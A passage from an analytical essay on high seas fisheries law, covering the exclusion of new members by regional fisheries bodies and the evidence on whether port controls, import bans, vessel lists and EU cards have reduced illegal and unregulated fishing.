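Calder's trawlers need only one port that will admit them and one buyer for their catch. About a quarter of coastal states remain outside the Port State Measures Agreement, and a party with few inspectors may admit vessels without proper checks. Calder's trawlers can also land their catch in Calder's own ports, to be eaten at home. The agreement does not cover a port State's own vessels in the same way. A party must still apply equally effective measures to them, but Calder may not be a party. These tools therefore work best for valuable species such as bluefin tuna and toothfish, which sell mainly in a few rich markets, and less well for cheap fish that sell in many countries.

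Owners can also hide behind layers of companies. A trawler may belong to a company in one country that is owned by a company in another, while the real owner is in a third. FAO's plan calls on states to cooperate in identifying these beneficial owners and to record their names. It also recommends giving each vessel an identification number that stays the same when its name or flag changes. The number makes the *Petrel* easier to track, but it does not show who profits from the vessel or stop that person from buying another trawler.

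Reflagging weakens measures aimed at states. In 2002 Russia told other members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) that the owner of several formerly Russian vessels had reflagged them to fish for redfish (NAFO, 2002). Russia was willing to investigate but wanted an official letter first. Writing to the new flag state may achieve little. NAFO (2003) recorded that Cyprus had not answered a letter Canada delivered after the 2002 meeting, and that the European Union was still waiting for replies to letters it sent to Belize and the Dominican Republic in August 2003.

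A red card against one flag can likewise lead owners to switch to another. Under FAO's plan, states should refuse to register vessels that change flags repeatedly to escape the rules, but a registry that depends on fees has a reason to accept them. Vessel lists hold up better against reflagging because a listing stays with the ship when its flag changes, provided that someone has recorded the ship's identification number and the next port checks it.

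## The objection that regional bodies exclude newcomers unfairly

Members of a regional body can defend closed ports and vessel lists most easily if an outsider can escape these measures by accepting the body's rules. Suppose Meridia, whose trawler the *Corvina* fished without a quota, applies to join the jack mackerel body and promises to follow every measure. The members reply that they have already divided the whole catch among themselves, so Meridia may join but will get a quota of only 50 tonnes, which one trawler could catch in a day. Meridia would have to obey all the rules in return for almost no fish, even though the members' fleets depleted the stock.

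Andrew Serdy, a law professor who represented Australia in the southern bluefin tuna dispute, thinks regional bodies commonly exclude newcomers unfairly. In the University of Southampton's *SMMI professor publishes book on international fisheries law* (2016), he accepts that treating unregulated fishing like illegal fishing can help prevent overfishing, but calls the method illegitimate because it shuts out states that had no part in the overfishing and benefits those that caused it. Economists call the difficulty over newcomers the new member problem, and Bailey ranks it with free riding among the most formidable barriers to cooperation over shared fish stocks.

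### What the Agreement promises

Under Article 8(3), states with a "real interest" in a fishery may join the regional body, and the members may not set terms that shut them out or discriminate against them. Article 10(i) requires the members to agree on how they will accommodate the fishing interests of new members. Article 11 lists what they must take into account when they decide how much a newcomer may fish:

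- the state of the stock and the amount of fishing already taking place
- the interests, fishing patterns and fishing practices of new and existing members
- each state's contribution to conservation, data collection and research
- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on the stock
- the needs of coastal States whose economies depend overwhelmingly on living marine resources
- the interests of developing states in the region whose own waters contain the stock.

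The article does not rank these factors, and members may consider others. If Meridia is a poor coastal State with no fishing record, the last two factors favour it, while a member with a large fleet and thirty years of research can rely on the second and third. The Agreement therefore gives Meridia a claim to membership and a fair hearing, but not to any particular tonnage. ANCORS's *Info paper on terminologies used in fisheries allocation discussions* (2022) notes that international law gives very little guidance on how to weigh such interests. ANCORS wrote the paper for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's committee on allocation, which first met in 2011.

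Articles 24 to 26 add duties towards developing states. Parties must avoid shifting a disproportionate burden of conservation onto these states and must help them take part in high seas fisheries, "including facilitating access to such fisheries". Parties must also cooperate to set up special funds, which can help developing states with the cost of legal disputes. The UN General Assembly established an assistance fund in 2003. Such a fund can pay for training or a delegate's flight to a meeting, but it cannot provide a quota, and the duty to facilitate access is subject to Article 11.

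### Who has a "real interest"

The Agreement does not define "real interest". Negotiators tried and failed to define it in the late 1990s, both for a new southeast Atlantic convention and in a working group of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO). In *The Concept of "Real Interest" and Other Aspects of Co-operation* (2000), Molenaar expected that the practice of regional bodies would decide its meaning.

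On a narrow reading, a state has a real interest only if its vessels already fish the stock or the stock occurs in its waters. This would let members exclude a state that sells its flag to foreign owners and has no other connection with the fishery. On a broader reading, a state qualifies if it seriously intends to fish and can control its vessels. A still broader reading would admit states that want only to protect the stock, though the phrase "real interest in the fisheries concerned" fits them less well.

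Under the narrow reading, a party such as Meridia would have to fish to prove its interest, but Article 17(2) forbids it to license vessels for a regulated stock until it joins the regional body or agrees to apply the measures. The narrow reading also fits poorly with the duty to help developing states enter high seas fisheries, since many of them have no fishing record. The broader reading is therefore more convincing, provided that members can still refuse a state that has shown it cannot control its fleet.

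Molenaar also warned that a narrow reading could defeat the members' own purpose. *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now* reports his argument that members that bar a state in this way cannot then hold it to Article 17(1) and (2), and would have no justification for boarding its vessels or taking other measures to deter them. His argument is strong where members refuse membership outright. It helps Meridia less if they admit it with a quota of 50 tonnes, because the Agreement sets no minimum quota for new members.

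### How past catches favour existing members

Most older regional bodies have often based quotas on each state's past catches. As the United Nations pointed out in 2003, neither the Convention nor the Agreement specifically mentions this criterion. Using past catches made the first quotas easier to negotiate, because each government could keep roughly what its fleet was already catching, but a state with no past catches starts with no quota.

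Quotas help to preserve the original shares. Serdy observes that once a quota limits a state's catch, the catch record mainly reflects the quota, and only a catch far below the quota would change it. Allocating quotas by past catch can also reward the wrong conduct. Brazil told the Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, in 1998 that a state's historic share of the catch also measured its responsibility for endangering the stock. Norway fished for tuna from the 1950s until 1986, when the fish stopped migrating to its area. Serdy argues that if a state loses its claim when it stops fishing, others have a reason to keep fishing a declining stock.

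ICCAT held four working group meetings on the subject between 1999 and 2001. The resulting criteria include past catches and the factors in Article 11, but do not rank them. Other regional bodies had very different rules when the United Nations compared them in 2003:

| Regional body | Treatment of new members in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization | Open to them, but offered new quotas only for previously unallocated stocks, once these recovered |
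| North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission | Existing members voted on admission; no criteria for quotas |
| Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna | Existing members had to agree on both admission and quota |
| Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission | Newcomers had to buy or transfer vessels already on its register |
| South East Atlantic Fisheries Organisation (not yet operating) | Open without a vote; criteria included Article 11 |
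| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (not yet operating) | Existing members had to agree by consensus; criteria included Article 11 |

### Korea, Iceland and South Africa

South Korea joined NAFO in 1993 and complained about its treatment in 1998 and 1999. In 1999 the members adopted a resolution on what future members could expect. It described the organization's stocks as fully allocated and directed newcomers to stocks without quotas and to the small share reserved for "others". The United States had proposed sharing the catch more broadly if stocks recovered, but met opposition. NAFO's later quota tables gave Korea 69 tonnes of redfish on the Flemish Cap, a fishing ground east of Newfoundland.

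Korea was more careful with southern bluefin tuna, and delayed joining the commission for that stock until it had negotiated a quota it could accept. Serdy suggests this may reflect its experience in the northwest Atlantic. It joined in 2001 with a quota of 1,140 tonnes. Korea already had vessels fishing the stock, so the members had much to gain from bringing it in, and staying out gave it leverage that a state with no fleet there would have lacked.

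Iceland, a coastal State for Atlantic bluefin tuna, began objecting to ICCAT's quotas in 1996, while still outside the commission, and joined in 2002. The members gave it 30 tonnes of eastern bluefin for 2003, out of a total of 32,000, rising to 60 tonnes by 2006. Iceland had caught little bluefin, so a small quota was consistent with its record. However, other coastal States in a similar position had received warnings rather than offers. In 2000 ICCAT's chairman wrote to non-members including Norway, Barbados and Mozambique, under an action plan for swordfish and bluefin tuna and a resolution on IUU catches.

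In April 2004 the southern bluefin tuna commission discussed how much of the catch to offer South Africa, whose waters the tuna enter. Only New Zealand pointed out that South Africa had rights as a coastal State, and that these justified more than the members were considering. South Africa became a cooperating non-member in 2006, and its limit for 2007 to 2009 was 40 tonnes a year out of a total of 11,810. After it joined the commission in 2016, it received 150 tonnes, and then 450 tonnes a year from 2018.

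These cases support the complaint that newcomers start with very little. They also suggest that a newcomer does better if it already has a fleet fishing the stock, as Korea did, or if the total quota is growing, as it was when South Africa joined. A state that does not fish while the stock is depleted, as the Agreement calls for, has neither advantage.

### Cooperating non-member status

A state that wants to become a cooperating non-member of the Pacific commission, WCPFC, sends a request with full details of its catches and a commitment to follow the commission's measures. A technical committee reviews the request, and the members decide at their annual meeting whether to accept it and what the state may do in the area. In recent years they have limited El Salvador to 29 days of purse seine fishing a year on the high seas, and Panama to supplying fuel and carrying other vessels' catch.

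A cooperating non-member has no vote on the measures it promises to follow. This may suit Panama, which earns money from carrier vessels, but it leaves a state that wants a larger quota with little influence. The southern bluefin commission's 2003 resolution required applicants to promise in writing, and to reaffirm every year, that they would follow its conservation measures and "all other decisions and resolutions". This can mean accepting a very small quota, or none.

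WCPFC's early decisions show how a body can use cooperating non-member status to keep states out. In 2006 the members were unenthusiastic about applications from Belize and Senegal, and told the executive director to advise Senegal to remove all its vessels from the area. In 2007 some participants worried that rejecting applicants might make the fishery harder to manage. Serdy questions how applicants could prove they had complied with measures that applied only to members and existing cooperating non-members.

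During the 2008 debate, participants raised illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing by applicants. Serdy replies that such fishing could not be illegal, because no rule yet bound the applicant, and was unlikely to be unreported, since the applicant had to disclose its catches. It could still be unregulated, but the applicant was offering to end that. He would presume that such a state is sincere. That seems a reasonable starting point, though a state that has broken the same promise before should have to show that it now controls its vessels.

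### The abstention doctrine

Serdy compares the modern treatment of newcomers with the abstention doctrine, which the United States promoted in the 1950s. Japanese vessels had gone to Bristol Bay, Alaska, in the 1930s to fish for salmon, and American fishermen feared losing a stock their government had paid to study and protect. In a treaty signed in Tokyo on 9 May 1952, Japan agreed with the United States and Canada to abstain from fishing certain stocks of salmon, halibut and herring off North America.

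Under the doctrine, a state that had not recently fished a stock on a substantial scale had to leave it alone if three conditions were met: more intensive fishing would not substantially increase the sustainable yield, the states already fishing the stock regulated their own catches to maintain or increase that yield, and scientists were studying the stock extensively.

The United States tried to turn this arrangement into a general rule. Experts debated the proposal at a conference in Rome in 1955, and the International Law Commission discussed it in its 1956 draft articles on the sea, but the 1958 Geneva convention on high seas fishing did not include it. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda compared the doctrine to acquiring property through long possession and called it "completely contrary to the concept of freedom of the high seas". The three governments amended the Tokyo treaty in 1978,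 after the United States and Canada had extended their fishing zones to 200 miles.

According to Serdy, the modern version of the doctrine is in one respect less demanding on existing fishing states. The original would have required them to keep a stock at the level that could produce its maximum sustainable yield. He argues that today's members exclude newcomers even though they are collectively unwilling to restore depleted stocks to that level, which current law also requires them to do.

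Yasuhiro Tsuru (2004) treated the Agreement's provisions as a revival of abstention. Serdy considers this an oversimplification, because the Agreement lets newcomers enter a fishery if they cooperate with the states already fishing. He instead blames the revival on members of regional bodies that treat staying out of the fishery altogether as the only way for newcomers to cooperate.

This exclusion now benefits distant-water states as well as coastal states, which explains Serdy's title, "We Are All Coastal States Now". In the southern bluefin case, Japan claimed that a provision protecting coastal states' decisions from compulsory dispute settlement also covered conservation decisions by other states. Serdy comments that Japan argued as if its long history in the fishery had made it a coastal state.

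Serdy argues that this conduct also helps explain why Articles 8 and 17 have not become customary law. Outsiders are free to fish as long as those articles do not bind them, so members have less reason to restrain their own fleets. A rule binding everyone would solve this problem, but outsiders have little reason to accept one if members use it to keep the whole catch. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, since governments may also reject the rule to avoid having their vessels boarded or to protect their freedom to fish. Despite the obstacles, some 12 states joined ICCAT between 1995 and 2003, several of them after the commission linked their vessels to violations.

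### The reply that a full stock has no spare catch

Members can answer that they are protecting the stock, which can sustain only a limited catch. Suppose the sustainable catch is 100,000 tonnes and ten members hold 10,000 each. If an eleventh state joins on equal terms, each member must give up about 909 tonnes, or the total must rise to 110,000. Governments find it easier to raise the total. When Korea and Taiwan entered the southern bluefin tuna arrangements, each received 1,140 tonnes while the three founding members kept their combined 11,750 tonnes, so the agreed total rose to 14,030. This may not have increased the actual catch much, since both fleets were already fishing, but the limit now allowed a larger catch from a depleted stock.

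Open entry can also discourage members from rebuilding a stock. Suppose ten members each give up 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, and the stock then yields an extra 40,000 tonnes a year. Each member's share of the increase is 4,000 tonnes, so it recovers the 15,000 tonnes it gave up in just under four years. If ten newcomers then claim equal shares of the increase, each state gets 2,000 tonnes and the original members need seven and a half years. The newcomers benefit from the first day because they gave up nothing. Gordon Munro, Annick Van Houtte and Rolf Willmann concluded in a 2004 paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which Serdy cites, that members will limit their catches enough for stocks to recover only if they can keep newcomers out.

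This reply is convincing where members have made the sacrifice, but much less so where they have not. Japan's southern bluefin quota fell from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 in 2007 after evidence emerged that its fleet had been exceeding its limit. South Africa, then limited to 40 tonnes, could reasonably have doubted that a larger quota for itself would be the main threat to the stock.

Members may also overestimate how many states want to enter. Serdy cites the economist Eric Li's observation that relatively few states fish a given stock even when access is open. Serdy (2008) also argues that a few new entrants may be the only states with enough economic interest to enforce the duty to let stocks recover. Existing members may prefer their present catches to a long rebuilding period, whereas a newcomer with almost no quota loses little by waiting. The newcomer would still need a legal right to share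 in the recovery, which members are reluctant to give.

### Making room without raising the catch

Members could reserve part of any future quota increase for newcomers. If a quota rises from 100,000 tonnes to 120,000 and members set aside a quarter of the increase, newcomers receive 5,000 tonnes and no member's quota falls. The rise in South Africa's share of the southern bluefin quota from about 0.3 percent to 2.5 percent as the total grew suggests that this can work. But such a reserve provides nothing while a stock is declining, and members have to agree in advance to share gains they expected to keep. They could also reserve part of the existing quota, which would help newcomers sooner but would require every member to accept a cut.

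Regional bodies could also make newcomers wait a fixed period before they receive a full share, so that members can first recover what they gave up. The Agreement contains no such rule. Serdy suspects that governments dislike waiting of any kind, since they already manage their fisheries for quick returns.

Tradable quotas would let Meridia buy 2,000 tonnes from a member that no longer wanted to fish them. The total would stay the same, and the seller would be paid for giving up its share. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission's vessel register already worked similarly, because a newcomer had to obtain a vessel that counted towards the existing fleet. In *The new entrants problem in international fisheries law*, Serdy favours wider quota trading, together with compulsory dispute settlement to moderate members' claims.

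Trading would not remove the unfairness he describes, because newcomers would have to pay the states whose fleets depleted the stock, and poor countries might be unable to afford the quotas. Parties could fund some purchases through the assistance that Article 25 requires, or give developing states an initial quota before trading began. It is also unclear what a buyer would own. Serdy (2024) thinks transferable quotas may help, but only if rights based on past high seas fishing have a sounder legal basis than they do now. Without one, Meridia could buy a 2,000-tonne quota and lose part of it when the members next renegotiated their shares.

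## Whether illegal and unregulated fishing by outsiders has fallen

Closed ports, import bans and vessel lists may drive outsiders off a stock, reduce violations by all fleets, or help the stock recover, and they can achieve one of these without the others. Suppose Calder recalled its six trawlers and members' vessels secretly took the same tonnage. Fewer outsiders would be fishing, but violations would rise because the quota binds only members, and the jack mackerel stock would be no better off. Most figures on IUU fishing combine the catches of members, outsiders and coastal States' own fleets, so they cannot be used to tell these outcomes apart.

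### The global estimates

Skippers hide illegal catches, so researchers have to infer their size. Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*, put the worldwide illegal and unreported catch at 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion.

They chose countries mainly by the size of the catch in their waters, added the high seas areas that regional bodies manage, and took up to four of the largest species in each. This gave them 292 fisheries with 46 percent of the reported world marine catch. For each fishery they used existing evidence, such as surveillance records, trade data, scientific surveys and expert opinion, to set lower and upper bounds on the illegal catch as a percentage of the reported catch. Where the evidence covered only some years, they adjusted the percentage for the other years according to known changes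 in management. Multiplying the percentages by reported catches gave an illegal catch of 5.1 to 12.0 million tonnes a year for 2000 to 2003. They then scaled this up to cover the other 54 percent of the world catch.

That last step more than doubles the total, and it assumes that illegal fishing is as common in the fisheries left out as in those examined. Expert opinion guided the bounds, so they are not a statistical confidence interval. The researchers valued the catch at one average price for all fish, about $900 a tonne on their figures, which is far too low for toothfish and too high for anchovy. They had less confidence in their estimate for the northwest Pacific, which makes up more than a quarter of the total for the 292 fisheries.

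Their regional table shows the illegal and unreported share falling in ten of fifteen regions between the early 1990s and 2000–2003. Some of the decline may reflect better information. In the western central Atlantic, for example, the share fell because the researchers could lower their upper bound on unreported tuna catches. They credit this to the trade documents that ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, had begun to require.

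The estimate is weak evidence about fishing by outsiders because it includes coastal fleets that break their own governments' rules. Agnew and colleagues found that illegal fishing was worse where governance was weaker. Governance scores statistically accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in illegal fishing between 54 countries, while fish prices and the size of a country's zone had no significant relationship with illegal fishing.

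Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila (2026), in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, give a newer figure of 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2019. This is much lower than the 2009 estimate, but the methods differ, so the gap may not reflect a real fall. Le Billon and colleagues start from reconstructions of unreported catch and assume that a share of it enters illicit trade. The same approach gives 7.7 to 14 million tonnes for 2005 to 2014, so the estimated volume rose by about 10 percent between the two periods. Their definition centres on fishing that breaks the law, so it could leave out trawlers such as Calder's.

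A narrower method is to survey fisheries enforcement officers. Donlan, Wilcox and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating illegal fishing from enforcement officers*, did this in Chile and estimated illegal fishing in 20 fisheries that account for about 70 percent of national landings. This works for a coastal State with officers in its ports, but no equivalent group of officers watches the high seas. The best evidence on outsiders therefore comes from individual fisheries where a regional body tracked particular vessels for years.

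### Toothfish in the Southern Ocean

Toothfish is a large Antarctic and sub-Antarctic fish that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass. *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*, an account by the secretariat of the Antarctic commission (CCAMLR), dates the first signs of illegal catches to 1993. By 1996 the fishing had spread from the South Atlantic to the southern Indian Ocean. The vessels found previously unfished stocks in waters that few patrol ships visited. Toothfish then sold for about $5 a kilogram and now sells for about $30.

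The commission estimated the illegal catch by multiplying the number of days that known vessels had fished in its area by a likely daily catch, usually that of licensed vessels nearby (CCAMLR, *Estimation of IUU Catches of Toothfish Inside the Convention Area*, 2010). If officials judged that a vessel had fished for 40 days at 5 tonnes a day, they added 200 tonnes to the estimate. They added nothing for a vessel that nobody saw, unless they later traced its landings.

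In 2001 TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, used trade records instead and reached a much higher figure. The table combines its estimate with official estimates reported by Agnew and colleagues, TRAFFIC and World Fishing.

| Season or year | Official estimate of illegal catch (tonnes) | Estimate from trade data (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | 33,700 | |
| 1999/2000 | 8,500 | 21,500 to 33,800 |
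| 2003 | 10,070 | |
| 2004 | 2,622 | |
| 2006/07 | 3,600 | |

Official figures show that the illegal catch fell by almost 90 percent in ten years, but it is hard to say which measure caused this. Most of the fall came before the commission introduced catch documents in 2000. France and Australia arrested 18 vessels around their sub-Antarctic islands between 1997 and 1999, which suggests that patrols caused much of the early decline. The illegal catch then rose despite the documents, before dropping by about three quarters between 2003 and 2004. NOAA (2004), the agency that ran US import controls, attributed much of that drop to its own efforts to keep poached toothfish out of the country.

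TRAFFIC's estimate points to a different explanation. If it was right, the illegal catch was still close to its peak in 1999/2000, and most of the real decline came after the documents were introduced. But trade records may overstate the illegal catch in the commission's area because they can include toothfish caught outside it.

Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, examined how vessel owners responded to enforcement. They collected public records of 147 suspected incidents at sea involving 72 vessels between 1995 and 2009, and compared the vessels' flags, fishing grounds and landing ports over three periods.

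| Period | Vessels identified | Most common flags | Recorded landing ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 31 | Argentina, Belize, Chile | Mainly in Mauritius and Namibia |
| 2000–2004 | 30 | Uruguay, Russia | Also Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore |
| 2005–2009 | 26 | Togo, Equatorial Guinea | Only one suspected landing on record |

At first many of the vessels flew the flags of the commission's own members, including Argentina and Chile. Members mostly struck vessels off their registers once patrols had identified them, and the owners then switched to the flags of non-members. When diplomats pressed those governments, the owners switched again, to the flags of states with weaker administrations. The flag States' average governance score fell steadily over the fifteen years, but their scores for political stability fell much less. This suggests to Österblom and colleagues that owners look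 for a government that is stable but unable to supervise them.

Owners also changed ports. Mauritius and Namibia eventually stopped the recorded landings. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean*, the main ports for illegal toothfish were Hong Kong, Singapore and Tanjong Priok in Indonesia, partly because they did not fully apply the catch documents. The longer voyages raised owners' costs, though some vessels avoided these trips by transferring fish at sea.

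These records overrepresent vessels that patrols and campaigners were already watching, and patrols became more frequent in the last period, so the vessel counts are not strictly comparable across periods. Österblom and colleagues also could not tell whether the vessels that disappeared had stopped fishing illegally or gone elsewhere. Some left South African waters because the toothfish there had run out, so their departure reduced the number of illegal vessels but did not mean the stock had been protected.

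The commission has kept lists of suspected vessels for many years, but owners could evade a listing by changing a ship's name and flag. In 2003 patrol ships chased the *Viarsa 1* for 7,200 kilometres from Heard Island before arresting it. The ship was then flying the flag of Uruguay, a commission member, and had earlier flown Belize's, according to Hakai Magazine.

By late 2014 campaigners were concentrating on six remaining vessels. That December the campaign group Sea Shepherd found one of them, the *Thunder*, in the Southern Ocean and followed it for 110 days. Nigeria removed the ship from its register during the chase. The *Thunder* sank off São Tomé and Príncipe in April 2015, and a court there convicted the captain and two of his officers. The New Zealand navy found three of the other vessels in January 2015 but failed to board them. By March 2016 authorities in Malaysia, Cape Verde,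 Senegal and Indonesia had detained the other five, and Indonesia had blown up one of them.

None of those four states belonged to the Antarctic commission. Its members had made the trade less profitable and the vessels well known, but they depended on outsiders' ports and coastguards to catch the last of them. It is uncertain how much illegal and unregulated fishing remains, because the commission stopped publishing estimates after 2010. Later figures come from COLTO, a coalition of licensed toothfish companies, which bases them on market prices and surveillance and considers the problem almost eliminated. The companies know the trade well, but they also benefit when buyers believe that toothfish is legally caught.

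### The Atlantic tuna import bans

ICCAT penalized flag states as well as vessels. At its 1996 meeting it told members to ban imports of Atlantic bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (1997), the US agency that carried out the bans. By 2003 ICCAT had named six more states and extended the bans to swordfish and bigeye tuna.

The dates below, which show when the United States published and lifted its own bans, come mainly from the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final Environmental Assessment, Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis, and Regulatory Impact Review* (2004). The last column follows the membership list in ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2024-25* (2025).

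| Flag State | Species | US bans published | US bans lifted | ICCAT member at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | Bluefin | 1997 | 2000 | Yes |
| Honduras | Bluefin, swordfish | 1997–2000 | 2004 | Yes |
| Belize | Bluefin, swordfish, bigeye | 1997–2002 | 2004 | Yes |
| Equatorial Guinea | Bluefin, bigeye | 2000–2002 | 2005 | Yes |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | Bigeye | 2002 | 2004 | Yes |
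| Cambodia | Bigeye | 2002 | 2005 | No |
| Sierra Leone | Bluefin, swordfish, bigeye | 2004 | 2005 | Yes |
| Bolivia | Bigeye | 2004 | 2012 | No |
| Georgia | Bigeye | 2004 | 2012 | No |

Equatorial Guinea was already a member when ICCAT acted against it, so the table contains eight outsiders, five of which later joined. Several governments also acted against particular vessels. Belize removed a substantial number from its register, which ICCAT (2002) called significant progress. The Federal Register's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Lifting Trade Restrictive Measures* (2005) gives the reasons for ending three other bans. Equatorial Guinea had cancelled the licences and flags of large longliners (vessels that fish with long lines of baited hooks). Sierra Leone had deregistered one vessel and drawn up a monitoring plan. Cambodia had deregistered vessels and changed the company that ran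 its register.

DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, concludes that efforts to persuade flag-of-convenience states to join regional bodies had little success, and that shutting their fish out of markets had much more effect. The timing supports her conclusion, since governments that had ignored ICCAT took the steps it wanted after the import bans. But other pressures increased in the same years, as ICCAT began to list individual vessels and Japan and Taiwan arranged to scrap some flag-of-convenience longliners.

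The American import bans could have had little direct effect, because the United States had imported no Atlantic bigeye from Cambodia or Equatorial Guinea since at least 1989, and none of the banned species from Sierra Leone. It published its ban on Sierra Leone in December 2004, weeks after ICCAT had decided to lift it. Any significant pressure must have come from other markets, especially Japan, which bought most of the world's high-grade tuna.

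The bans also did not make the registries reliable. Six of the nine flags in the table appear in Österblom and colleagues' records of suspected toothfish vessels for 2005 to 2009. Equatorial Guinea, which had satisfied ICCAT in 2004, accounted for 23 percent of the records that gave a flag. The European Union later issued red cards to Belize and Cambodia (*Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing*, 2016) and, in 2017, to St Vincent and the Grenadines. Panama has been a member of ICCAT since the 1990s, yet it received its second yellow card in 2019, according to Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?*. A government can remove the vessels that one regional body complains about and keep selling its flag to other vessels.

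### What followed port controls and EU cards

Port controls have clearly reduced illegal fishing in at least one case. After members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission began coordinated checks on landings of Barents Sea cod, illegal and unreported catches fell from 50 percent of the reported catch to 20 percent, according to Agnew and colleagues. The fishery suits port controls because most of the fish goes to a few European ports. However, the main offenders were members' own trawlers, so the case does not show that port controls deter outsiders.

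Elsewhere vessels have found ways around inspections. Le Billon and colleagues cite evidence that fishing vessels under suspicion are more likely to visit strict ports after they have met a carrier ship at sea. By then they have probably transferred the suspicious catch. High-risk carriers under flags of convenience tend to use ports with little capacity for inspection. A port can therefore record many clean inspections while the illegal fish is landed somewhere else. Le Billon and colleagues call for more research into how well stronger port controls work.

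The effects of EU cards are harder to measure. South Korea received a yellow card in 2013, increased its penalties and tightened its monitoring of distant-water vessels, and had the card lifted in 2015. This shows that a government will change its laws to protect valuable exports. But the European Commission lifts a card when it is satisfied with a country's reforms, and does not have to show that the illegal catch has fallen. The effect could be tested by comparing the share of illegal fish in EU imports over time. Le Billon and colleagues cite an estimate that illegal products made up $1.5 billion of the $23.5 billion in seafood that the EU bought from outside in 2007, three years before it began to require catch certificates. A comparable estimate for a recent year would show whether the share had changed.

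A card may also lead owners to move their vessels to another register. IMCS Network's *Use of African Flag Registries by High Risk Fishing Operators* describes owners who exploit African flags to avoid effective oversight. Oceana's *Beyond the Flag* (2025) found that foreign companies owned more than one in six large fishing vessels, and that legal ownership information was unavailable for over 60 percent of them. Foreign ownership is often lawful, and a count at one moment cannot show that the cards caused any vessel to move. But without ownership information, researchers cannot easily follow an owner's fleet from one flag to the next.

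### What satellites show

Most large vessels carry a transmitter that broadcasts their position, but crews can switch it off. Satellite radar can detect ships even when they aren't broadcasting. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with the broadcasts and found that 72 to 76 percent of mapped industrial fishing did not appear in public tracking systems.

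This does not measure illegal fishing, because many countries do not require their vessels to broadcast. The radar images also covered mainly coastal waters, where few of the vessels would be outsiders to a regional body. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* covered almost 1.2 million square kilometres of more distant waters in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. It found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia, Kiribati or northern Réunion, and vessels that did not broadcast fished in much the same places as those that did.

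Vessels can also fish openly where no rules apply. For a 2023 paper, *Fishing through the cracks*, Katherine Seto and colleagues tracked the world's squid fleet using position broadcasts and night-time satellite images of the bright lamps that vessels use to attract squid. They found that fishing effort grew by 68 percent between 2017 and 2020, and 86 percent of it was in unregulated areas. No regional body manages the squid in one of the busiest grounds, just outside Argentina's zone.

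The gap Article 17(2) leaves for stocks without conservation measures therefore matters in practice, and port bans and vessel lists do little to fill it. A regional body cannot list a vessel for breaking measures that nobody has adopted, and a port State has no catch limit to check the vessel's catch against. When members tighten the rules for tuna or toothfish, owners can move their money into squid without breaking any regional rule. Seto and colleagues' figures show that squid fishing has grown but do not establish that owners moved into it for this reason.

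### Violations by licensed and member fleets

Pacific governments have the best figures on who commits violations. The region's fisheries agency commissioned two studies from the consultancy MRAG Asia Pacific. The first estimated that IUU activity involved 306,440 tonnes of tuna a year, worth $616 million, between 2010 and 2015. According to SPC's *Quantifying illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing in the Pacific Islands* (2022), this estimate was presented as a "first cut", and much of the data was considered highly uncertain. The second study, *The Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing in the Pacific* (2021), is the source of the widely cited figure of $333 million a year. It covers 2017 to 2019 and estimates the volume at 192,186 tonnes.

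Global Fishing Watch's *Enhanced transshipment monitoring is key in reducing illegal catch* presents the lower figure as a substantial decrease, but the consultants attributed most of the difference to better information, according to RNZ's *Illegal fishing in Pacific much lower than 2016 level, says report*. Illegal fishing may also have fallen, but the two totals are not enough to establish that. The $333 million is the value of the fish at first sale. The islands lost less than that, because they would have received only part of the value if the catch had been legal.

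Both studies found that licensed vessels caused most of the problem. Saving Seafood reported that the first attributed only 4 percent of the losses to unlicensed "pirates". *Pacific-licensed vessels top IUU fishing list in the region by misreporting catch* (Toito'ona 2022) reports that most of the IUU catch in the second came from misreporting, and that purse seiners, which surround whole schools of tuna with a net, accounted for 89 percent of the volume. A vessel can misreport without catching more fish. For example, a skipper who records bigeye as skipjack damages the scientific data even if the total weight is correct.

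The Pacific result cannot be generalized to every ocean. Coastal States there control access to many of the best tuna grounds, and licensed fleets take most of the catch, so those fleets would commit most of the violations even if they broke the rules less often than outsiders. In *Trade Restrictions and RFMO Membership*, DeSombre puts fishing by non-members in the Southern Ocean at more than 67 percent of the total in 1999, compared with about 10 percent in ICCAT's area.

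Members' share of violations can also rise because excluding outsiders has worked. Suppose outsiders and members each take 50 tonnes illegally, so members account for half the illegal catch. If port closures cut the outsiders' catch to 5 tonnes, the members' share rises to 91 percent even though their own catch has not changed. The claim that most violations now come from members or licensed fleets is well supported in the Pacific and plausible for other tuna fisheries. It supports stricter control of members, but not leaving ports open to outsiders.

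### Whether the stocks are healthier

A December 2025 study led by Duke University researchers assessed 16 regional bodies (Cusick 2025, *High seas fisheries regulators fall short on conservation*). The researchers graded each body on 100 questions, and scores ranged from 29.5 to 61.5, averaging 46. According to Oceanographic Magazine's *Global fisheries bodies 'falling short' ahead of High Seas Treaty*, they also found that 56 percent of the fish stocks these bodies manage are overexploited or too depleted to replenish naturally. The Global Seafood Alliance described the same stocks as "overexploited or in decline", which is looser because a declining stock can still be large enough to fish.

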